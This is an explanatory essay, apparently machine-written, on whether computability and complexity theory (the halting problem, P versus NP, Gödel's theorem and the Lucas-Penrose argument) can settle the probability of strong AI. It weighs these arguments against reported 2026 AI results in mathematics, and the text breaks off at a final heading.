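# Can the probability of strong AI be estimated from computer science theory alone?

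## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. Most people now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Theoretical computer science is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems computers can solve, how much time and memory they need, and what a machine can learn from examples. It includes many proofs that no computer can do certain things, and writers have long tried to draw conclusions about strong AI from these proofs.

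Published answers differ widely. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof that building a human-like mind by machine learning is computationally intractable. They conclude that any system engineers make in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like one. The physicist David Deutsch argues, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, that AGI "must be possible" because a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical process. Kinney, in *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, doubts that anyone can work out an answer. Kinney argues that calculating probabilities from a theory of how the world works is so hard in general that even a leading machine learning researcher's estimate deserves little trust.

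### Which abilities, and whose

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. The question here concerns only ability, so a machine that could do everything a person can do would count even if it had no inner life.

"Human ability" is hard to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ by age, schooling, culture and available tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or time limit for doing them. One option is to compare AI with a particular kind of person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities, with tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored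 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

Other definitions give other results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It tests this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based purely on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological profiles, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence of machines replacing workers. Since a probability is assigned to a specific statement, changing the definition of AGI can change the probability before any theorem is applied.

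### Possible, feasible, and by when

People who argue about strong AI often run three claims together. Strong AI is *possible* if some program, on a computer with as much time and memory as it needs, would have the required abilities. It is *feasible* if people could build and run such a program with resources they can actually get. It *arrives by a given date* if somebody has done so by then. Arrival requires feasibility and feasibility requires possibility, so the probabilities nest:

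P(arrives by the date) ≤ P(feasible) ≤ P(possible)

A proof that strong AI is impossible would therefore reduce all three probabilities to zero, but a proof that it is possible would only set the last one to 1 and leave the other two almost unconstrained.

Deutsch's argument is only about possibility, and it includes the proviso "given enough time and memory". He saw no conflict between that and pessimism about dates. The points discussed in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk by Deutsch and Siskin, include that AGI is inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it is imminent. Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, so they do not contest possibility. They dispute feasibility, and borrow a line from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about flying pigs, which are also possible in principle. Rapaport (2023) draws the same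 distinction in response to Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. He objects that they show AGI to be impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, but do not show it to be logically impossible.

### Computability and the halting problem

A problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure gives the right answer for every input, with no limit on time or memory. The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input.

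The proof begins by supposing that someone has written a program H that solves the problem. For any program p and input x, H always finishes, and it outputs "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs forever. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", D enters an endless loop; if H outputs "no", D stops.

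When D runs on its own text, it either stops or loops. If it stops, then H must have output "yes", which makes D loop. If it loops, then H must have output "no", which makes D stop. Both cases are contradictory, and the only assumption was that H exists, so H cannot exist.

Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that, strictly speaking, the paper doesn't contain the name, the modern statement or the self-referential proof. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, partly supports the view that Martin Davis first stated and named the problem in a 1958 book. The result itself is not in doubt, and Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, had a computer check it.

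The theorem excludes only a program that can tell "in every case" whether another will terminate, as the computer scientist Christopher Strachey put it in a 1965 version of the proof quoted by the blogger egdaylight. Many cases are easy. For example, a program that contains no loops and never calls itself always stops, and a simple scan of its text can establish that. A machine that judged programs as well as a good programmer does, with the occasional mistake or "don't know", would not contradict the proof.

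### P, NP and NP-hardness

A computable problem may still take far too long to solve. A computer can check whether any two numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to zero by trying every pair. A list of 60 numbers has 1,770 pairs, which a computer can try in an instant, and a list of 120 has 7,140, about four times as many. Running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time.

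Another problem is to decide whether any group of the numbers, of whatever size, adds up to zero. In the list −9, −4, 1, 3, 6, 14, the numbers −4, 1 and 3 do. Checking such a group is quick, but finding one in a long list can take far longer. Sixty numbers form about a billion billion groups, so a machine that tried a billion a second would need about 36 years to try them all, and every number added to the list doubles the time. Faster methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every list.

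NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time if it gets a suitable hint, such as the group −4, 1, 3. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The group-sum problem is NP-hard. The problem behind Kinney's doubts is also NP-hard. It is to decide whether a given proposition in a belief network (a graph of propositions with the conditional probabilities that link them) has a nonzero probability of being true.

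Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, every NP-hard problem is intractable, meaning that it is solvable in principle but not in polynomial time. An argument about AI that infers intractability from NP-hardness therefore relies on an unproved assumption.

### Worst cases and average cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each size. If all the numbers in the list are positive, no group of them adds up to zero, and a computer can check this in one pass. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives a standard example, SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". SAT is NP-hard, but a fast method always works if every condition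 mentions at most two variables. The NP-hardness of SAT therefore doesn't show that a particular SAT problem is hard.

Average-case analysis measures how long a method takes on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, so the result depends on the distribution. Some distributions are hard, and much of cryptography relies on that. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* is right that someone facing one instance of an NP-hard problem may exploit a regularity in it, accept an approximate solution, or find a way to avoid the problem. But it goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer about the bounds on AI.

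### Learning from examples

Today's AI systems learn most of what they do from data, so limits on what can be learned also matter. A learning method receives sample inputs paired with correct outputs and has to produce a program that does well on new inputs. Guerzhoy gives examples of an easy and an impossible learning task. Sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint is easy to learn. Predicting messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key that the sender uses only once, is impossible to learn if the training data leave out the key, even though anyone who has the key can easily encrypt a message.

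What a method can learn also depends on its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make it good at some patterns and poor at others. Suppose the inputs are strings of three binary digits, of which there are eight, and a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no label for seven of them. Exactly two rules fit those seven labels, and they disagree about the eighth string. If all rules are equally likely, no method can predict the eighth label better than a coin toss. This is a small example of the "no free lunch" theorems. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises them as showing that every learning method performs equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. Real problems are not spread evenly over all the possible ones. Natural images, for example, are highly structured, and convolutional neural networks, whose bias suits that structure, learn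 to classify them.

### What kind of probability this is

A fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six. This is an objective chance, a fact about the die that a long run of throws would bear out. A credence is a person's degree of belief, and two people with different information can reasonably hold different credences. A probability that strong AI is possible is a credence rather than an objective chance, because strong AI either is possible or is not, and no one can rerun history and count the outcomes. The same is true of a probability given to an unproved mathematical statement. Philosophers call uncertainty about such statements logical uncertainty.

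A probability that strong AI is possible therefore has to be a credence. A credence can still be useful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risks of AI with those of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on, and observes that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and contested figures drawn from expert judgement. The question is then whether the theorems determine what a reasonable person's credence should be.

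### From a theorem to a probability

Arguments from theory to strong AI nearly always start with a theorem, T, which is certain. They add a connecting premise, B, which is not a theorem and which applies T to real machines or real minds. From T and B they draw a conclusion about A, the claim that strong AI is feasible (or possible, depending on the argument). For instance, if T is the undecidability of the halting problem, B might be the premise that a machine must decide halting in every case to match human ability. That premise is very hard to believe, since people cannot do that either.

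The rule for combining the pieces is

P(A) = P(A|B) P(B) + P(A|not B) P(not B)

where P(A|B) is the credence in A on the supposition that B is true. Suppose that B, joined to T, rules strong AI out, so that P(A|B) = 0. Suppose also that someone gives B a credence of 0.2 and thinks that, if B is false, strong AI has a probability of 0.6. Then P(A) = 0 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A flawless theorem has taken twelve percentage points off. With P(B) = 0.9 the answer drops to 0.06. To get down to one in a million, the same person would have to allow B less than two chances in a million of being false, which is a lot of confidence to have in any claim about how minds work.

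Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this formula to scientific reports that give catastrophes tiny probabilities. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They add that, for the same reason, an event can have a probability above zero even when a report claims it is impossible. They also distinguish errors in an argument's background theory, its model of the case at hand, and its calculations. A correct theorem rules out errors in the calculations but not in the connecting premise, which is part of the model.

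Being certain of a theorem T does not make a claim B more probable. If P(T) = 1, then P(B|T) = P(B and T) / P(T) = P(B), so conditioning on T leaves the credence in B unchanged. Someone who meets a theorem for the first time may well learn something from the proof that changes their mind about B, but once T is certain, checking it further, by computer or otherwise, does not change the credence in B.

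The same arithmetic applies to optimistic arguments. Deutsch's argument needs the premise that a computer can emulate everything a brain does. If we assign that premise a probability of 0.95, and say that strong AI is certainly possible if it is true and has a 0.3 chance of being possible if it is false, the probability that strong AI is possible is 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.965. This result is high because we gave a high probability to a premise about physics, and it covers only whether strong AI is possible.

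Theory alone could settle the matter if B were a theorem. For arguments about learning, Guerzhoy explains that a proof about human behaviour needs a rigorous mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. The disagreement over what "human-level" means is therefore part of the mathematical difficulty. The 0.6 in the first example, the probability of strong AI if the premise fails, did not come from a theorem either.

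### Five kinds of sceptical argument

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts connecting premises by what they claim. It addresses whether language models of the present type, which generate text one piece at a time, can produce language at a human level, a narrower subject than strong AI.

| Kind | The claim about human-level language | An argument that Guerzhoy places here |
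|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No program can produce it | Roger Penrose's, from Gödel's theorem |
| Intractable | A program could, but would take far too long | Jerry Fodor's, on working out which beliefs a new event affects |
| Unlearnable | A fast program could exist, but language models cannot learn it from feasible amounts of data | Van Rooij and colleagues' |
| Not representable | Language models lack the capacity to encode it | The "stochastic parrots" comparison with simple word-sequence statistics |
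| Category error | Producing language is not computation in the first place | Bender and Koller's, that text alone cannot teach meaning |

Guerzhoy further divides the uncomputable and intractable kinds into arguments that a limit exists, which need a proof, and arguments that one may exist, which are conjectures. Fodor's argument is of the second kind. Brcic and Yampolskiy had earlier grouped impossibility theorems from across AI by mechanism, but they assume that intelligent behaviour is computable and deal mostly with the limits of safety and control.

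Some arguments against strong AI rule out more designs than others. If human-level language were uncomputable, no computer of any design could produce it, and strong AI would be impossible on any ordinary machine. A proof that language models cannot represent or learn human-level language would not rule out other designs.

Guerzhoy also raises a difficulty for the intractable and unlearnable kinds, which normally depend on the assumption that P and NP differ. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because intractability describes how the resources required grow as problems get larger, and evolution is one case of one size. A process can also be tractable for a planet over billions of years and still be infeasible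 for a company.

The main finding is that a surprising number of the arguments are about learnability, including many that seem to make a stronger claim. One example is Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. Mathematical results on neural networks suggest that a large enough network could encode a world model, so the remaining dispute is whether training on text would ever produce one. Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments that can be stated precisely are far from proof, usually because cognitive science is not developed enough or because the available results cover only worst cases.

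Claims about learnability have the advantage that people can test them by training a model. In 2020 Bender and Koller looked at how the language model GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could do the task. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, came out the same year and could do it.

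## Gödel's theorem, the halting problem and machine mathematics

Guerzhoy describes five kinds of sceptical argument, and the kind based on uncomputability would rule out the most. Its best-known version starts from a theorem about mathematical proof that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A later argument, from complexity theory, concludes only that finding proofs will stay hard for machines. This is a claim about practice, so people can check it against what machines do.

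### The first incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a precise language together with axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Gödel's theorem applies to every formal system F that meets these conditions:

- F is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A computer program can list F's axioms and check its proofs.
- F can prove the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

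For any such F, there is a statement about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor disprove. Dean and Naibo (2024) add in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that the statement can always have the simple form "every whole number has property P", where a computer can check P for any one number.

Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that facts about what F can prove became facts about whole numbers. He then built a statement, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because F is strong enough to verify that a given proof is valid. That would amount to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. Showing that F also cannot disprove G requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser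 found a modified statement for which consistency is enough.

The undecidability of the halting problem leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose F proves no falsehoods. If F could also prove, for every program and input, whether the program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing F's proofs until it found the answer. No program can solve the halting problem, so there are programs that run forever although F has no proof that they do.

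### Lucas's argument in steps

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds cannot be machines. *Godel on the mathematician's mind and Turing Machine* (Hipólito, 2014) points to an earlier anti-mechanist argument in Nagel and Newman's *Gödel's Proof* (1958). The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument is sound, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle.

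Lucas's reasoning comes down to six steps:

1. A machine is a physical instance of a formal system, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some system F.
2. Suppose that a certain machine is a complete model of a mathematician's mind. F then contains exactly the arithmetical statements that the mathematician can see to be true.
3. F is consistent and strong enough for simple arithmetic.
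4. By Gödel's theorem, F has no proof of its statement G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
5. The mathematician can see that G is true.
6. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model after all. The same reasoning works against any other machine.

Step 4 is the theorem itself, and most critics attack step 5. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true. Any reasonably strong F can prove this conditional too, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. By step 2, F contains everything in arithmetic that she could ever see to be true, so step 5 assumes she knows that all her own arithmetical reasoning is free of contradiction. No consistent machine of this kind can prove that about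 itself, and critics and defenders of the argument disagree about whether people can do better.

There is little historical evidence that people can reliably tell whether a set of axioms is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic. In 1902, while the second volume of this work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

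Another difficulty is that the mathematician needs a full description of F to write down G. If she is a machine, that description is enormously long, and she could have it without being able to tell that it described her. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument leaves open the possibility that people are machines but cannot find out which machines they are.

### Fallible machines, and Penrose's answers

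Alan Turing had rejected an argument of this sort in the late 1940s, objecting to step 3. The theorems restrict only machines that never contradict themselves, so they put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. In 1950 he added that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has outdone only that machine, since another machine could answer it. For instance, adding G to F as an axiom gives a stronger system that proves G, though that system has an unprovable statement of its own.

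A machine that can revise its answer can eventually reach the right one for every case of the halting problem. Given a program and an input, it first answers "runs forever", then runs the program and changes its answer to "stops" if the program ever does. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because nobody looking at the answer "runs forever" can tell whether it is final. But it does show how much the theorems depend on machines that can't revise their answers. Mathematicians also revise their answers, and sometimes withdraw proofs they have published.

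Gödel's own conclusion was more cautious than Lucas's. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind can ever solve. He favoured the first alternative but thought he had established only that one or the other must hold. The second would not rule out strong AI, since a machine with the same limits as people would still match them.

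Cole Wyeth's essay *Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound calculation procedure". A sound procedure yields only truths. The word "knowably" leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a procedure that is unsound, or one that is sound but that they cannot know to be sound.

Marvin Minsky argued that people believe false things and so need not be consistent. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that the argument from Gödel's theorem concerns the unassailable truths that remain. This reply deals with careless mistakes, but it is less convincing about errors like Frege's, which lay in the axioms and might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

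Penrose tried to close the second way out with a new argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. Suppose that I am F. I am sure that my reasoning is sound, so F must be sound, and so must the larger system F*, which is F plus the statement "I am F". The Gödel statement of F* must then be true. But I derived it from the supposition that I am F, so F* can prove it too. No sound system can prove its own Gödel statement, so I am not F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the mistake is to be certain of one's own soundness. A reasoner with that certainty can derive a contradiction without supposing anything about machines, so the contradiction is no evidence that people aren't machines.

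Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it, although they disagree about where it goes wrong. In the formula for P(A), the connecting premise is that mathematicians can know their own reasoning to be consistent. Someone who gives that premise a credence of 0.05 and accepts all the other steps should make their probability of strong AI a twentieth lower than it would otherwise be.

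### What would follow for behaviour

Even if the argument is sound, the only failure it identifies in a given machine is that the machine never produces G as true. G is a statement about whole numbers, and it would be far too long to read if F were a model of a person. No employer, examiner or research mathematician needs anyone to assert G, and a programmer could add it to the machine by hand.

More generally, a person makes only finitely many statements in a lifetime, and for any finite list of statements there is a machine that produces it, because the list can be stored in the machine. Wyeth makes the same point about the halting problem. For programs of a fixed size, there is a circuit that always answers correctly because it contains a huge table of the answers. Nobody knows how to fill in such a table, so this doesn't show how to build strong AI. But it does mean that Gödel's theorem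 cannot rule out a machine that passes any given finite test of ability. An argument that such a machine would take too long to build or run needs a theorem about resources.

A defender of Lucas could say that the mathematician understands why G is true, while the machine merely has it in a list. That may be so, but strong AI is a matter of ability, so this difference would not change its probability. Penrose went further and held that a computer cannot even properly simulate what the brain does, because the brain uses some non-computable physical process. If he is right, people should be able to do some things that machines cannot, and pure mathematics is an obvious place to look for them.

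### From unprovable statements to proofs that are hard to find

Few mathematicians ever meet a statement that their axioms cannot settle. What usually stops them is that a proof may exist and they can't find it. In a 1973 report on AI, James Lighthill blamed the disappointing progress of theorem-proving programs on a "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of combinations that a program has to consider. Michael Rabin argued the next year, in a paper called "Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence", that the trouble might be inherent in the problem. Dean and Naibo bring this argument up to date. Their premises are these:

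1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of the general problem of proof-finding accurately measures how difficult that is.
2. For a wide range of axioms and logics, the general problem has high complexity.
3. If a problem has high complexity, it is inherently difficult to decide arbitrary instances of it with computers that people can build and use.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

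No program can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics. A program can search through all possible proofs and will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise it will search forever. A program that always gave the right answer would also solve the halting problem.

Weaker axioms make the problem solvable in principle but leave it extremely hard. Presburger arithmetic deals with the addition of whole numbers and leaves out multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure in 1930 that decides every statement in it. Michael Fischer and Rabin later proved that any such procedure is sometimes hopelessly slow. For every sufficiently large length n, some statement of that length takes it more than

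2^(2^(cn))

steps, where c is a fixed positive number. When cn is 5, that is about 4 billion steps, and when cn is 10 it is a number with 309 digits. Some of the true statements also have no proof shorter than a bound of this kind, so even someone who guessed every line correctly could not finish writing the proof down.

The logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone is easier, but Dean and Naibo count it as intractable too. Deciding whether a formula is true whatever the truth values of its parts is among the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers a computer can check in polynomial time if given a suitable hint. If NP and coNP are different, as most experts believe, infinitely many logical truths have only infeasibly long proofs in any conventional proof system.

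Working mathematicians care mainly about proofs short enough for someone to check. Finding such a proof can be framed as the problem of deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem is in NP, because a proposed proof can be checked in polynomial time, and it is also NP-hard. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast the running time of the best method must grow with n. He saw that if it grew only like n or n², a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. If P and NP are different, no method finds short proofs in polynomial time in every case. Checking every possibility is infeasible, since an alphabet of ten symbols allows more than 10^1,000,000 texts of up to a million symbols.

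### The examples behind the prediction

Dean and Naibo examined in detail three of the open questions that computers had already settled. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, which asks whether three short axioms are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the kind of algebra that underlies simple logic. The successful run took eight days and about 2.6 million attempts at rewriting terms, and it produced a 13-line derivation. A human-proved lemma had first reduced the question to a form the program could handle.

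The second result concerns whole numbers a, b and c for which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016, Marijn Heule and colleagues asked whether the numbers from 1 to n could each be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. Using a computer program, they found that this is possible for n up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. The proof took up more than 200 terabytes.

In the third, a Google DeepMind system called FunSearch improved a bound on cap sets, which are collections of points with no three evenly spaced in a line. A language model proposed short programs for building cap sets, and the system scored them and gave the best ones back to the model as prompts. After about 2.5 million rounds, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous best of 496.

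Dean and Naibo see brute force in all three results, because a general-purpose procedure generated and tested more candidates than any person could survey. They also point out that each result amounts to a claim that some object with a checkable property exists, which a search can prove by finding the object. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is equivalent to a claim that every whole number has a certain checkable property. A search could refute it by finding one exception but could never prove it, because there would always be more numbers to check. Mathematicians have usually settled famous questions of this sort with analogies, tools from distant fields or new abstract theories.

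From this they predicted that the influence of AI on mathematics would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". They allowed that a machine might one day solve a high-profile problem by something like brute force, though that could be a long way off. They knew of no such case so far, and said that one would be "highly germane" to their argument. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had predicted otherwise in 2000, as The Decoder recounts in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He expected a short golden age in which computers would do the boring parts, followed within the century by computers good enough at proving theorems to revolutionise pure mathematics completely.

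### What happened in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 long-standing problems from across mathematics. Its agents had worked for weeks, and the average solution took computing power equal to about three hours of reasoning by the company's public models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The month before, the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. That solution concerns a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that most of the October solutions came from a single prompt and that they covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking.

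The Riemann hypothesis came next. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

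The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the proof relies on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The proof therefore lies within a fixed formal system of the kind that Gödel's theorem covers. The theorem guarantees that some statements of the same logical form as the Riemann hypothesis have no proof in that system, but the hypothesis itself does have one.

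The certification also bears on step 5 of Lucas's argument. Two of the checking programs come with a proof that they can never accept a false result, but the Lean and Mathlib communities describe that proof as "relative to set theory". Set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Mathematicians trust it because of long experience and because its axioms seem right to them, and a machine could have the same kinds of reasons to trust it.

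The proof does not fit Dean and Naibo's description of what machines can do. The statement has the "every whole number" form, which a search for an object cannot prove. The method came from an analogy with earlier work, in which Sergei Stepanov had proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in 1969 for an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In his note on the proof, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

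The pace was also much faster than in the past. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by AI Impacts, gives a rough historical rate. About half of the conjectures notable enough for Wikipedia were still open after 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve three or four problems a year from a list of 500, and would need more than 25 years to solve the 90 that OpenAI's agents solved within weeks. The two lists are different, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

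The run of solutions in 2026 is compatible with the undecidability of proof-finding in general and with the lower bound for Presburger arithmetic. Those results concern all statements, or the hardest statements of each length, so solving any number of particular problems would not contradict them. The run does count against the second half of the first premise, that the complexity of the general problem accurately measures the difficulty mathematicians face. Such a run would be very surprising if that were true, and less surprising if the problems that interest mathematicians are mostly much easier than the worst case.

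### What Dean and Naibo could still maintain

Dean and Naibo saw this weak point and discuss the possibility that questions which arise naturally in mathematics are easier than arbitrary ones. They call the issue "of considerable import" and note that nobody has a systematic theory of it. As a comparison, they cite primality testing, where a special test makes numbers of the form 2^m − 1 easier to check than others of similar size. They could now say that the events of 2026 have made the need for such a theory obvious. Without one, no one can tell in advance which of the remaining problems are easy enough to solve.

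They could also point to the failures. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems, and more than 90% remained unsolved. The company has not released data on which ones. The Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* counted five Millennium Prize problems still open in October. The Riemann proof reduced that to four: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills mass gap. There will always be infinitely many open questions, and those that survive one wave of attempts will tend to be harder. But thezvi observes that OpenAI was trying much less hard than it could have, so the failure rate is a poor guide to what is out of reach.

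A third defence is that people did part of the work. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and supplied a central idea, so the proof was not fully automated. Dean and Naibo had themselves called for a careful account of how people and machines divide such work. This defence is much weaker for the October results, most of which began with one general instruction.

They might also argue that the machines are still searching, since every provable statement has a proof somewhere in the list of all proofs, and finding it is, in a weak sense, a search for an object. But Dean and Naibo defined brute force by the fact that it ignores the content of the problem, and adapting Stepanov's method to the whole numbers depends on that content. If "brute force" includes such work, it also includes what human mathematicians do, and the term no longer distinguishes their methods from the machines'.

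Finally, they could say that finding a proof is only part of mathematics. The machine-generated write-up of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge said that he had yet to master much of the mathematics around it. The International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for work on prime numbers, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. This is a fair point about understanding, but it doesn't support their thesis, which was about finding proofs. The case also reverses the order they took to be typical, in which someone first has the creative idea and others later do the routine work of writing it out formally.

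### Ways round a worst-case bound

Well before these results, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answered the broader argument that most important tasks are computationally hard, so even a very capable AI could do them only slightly better than people. Nathan Myhrvold, a proponent of this argument, wrote that people who can work at the edge of computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in this sense, yet machines already play them far better than any person. The essay lists seven ways round a complexity bound. The last column applies each of them to mathematics.

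| Way round the bound | Gwern's example | In finding proofs |
|---|---|---|
| The bound rests on an assumption that may be false | P might equal NP | Still an open question; undecidability does not depend on it |
| Use chance, and accept some errors | Randomised methods, which a user can run several times | A model can propose faulty proofs if a checker rejects them |
| Do well on typical inputs | Exact shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities | Problems that interest mathematicians may be easier than arbitrary ones |
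| Specialise | Sorting numbers takes fewer steps than sorting arbitrary items | Models learn from existing mathematics |
| Accept an approximate answer | A route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest | No use for the proof itself, but a weaker theorem can come first |
| Change the problem | Lines on a warehouse floor for robots to follow | Prove a related statement that serves the same purpose |
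| Solve problems that people cannot or will not | Working out where a photograph was taken from its pixels | Write proofs of millions of lines |

The October release illustrates several of these. OpenAI's most striking result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which shows that a whole strip contains no zeros and is enough for many of the same purposes. The model was also fallible in the way Turing had in mind. According to thezvi, OpenAI withdrew three of the original 722 manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs. Checking a formal proof is easy compared with finding one, so a system can tolerate many bad guesses as long as a reliable checker catches them.

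Gwern also argues that complexity classes ignore differences that matter a great deal in practice. Two methods in the same class can differ in speed by a factor of thousands, and an agent with more computers can do more. Small advantages also add up. Based on their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Dean and Naibo are right that parallel hardware cannot change how difficulty grows with problem size, but none of the 2026 results required such a change.

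Scott Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, points out that if P and NP are different, brains plausibly face the same complexity limits as computers. To surpass people, an AI would need only better imperfect rules of thumb than theirs. Strong AI only has to match human mathematicians, so equally good ones would be enough.

### Fixed programs and learning machines

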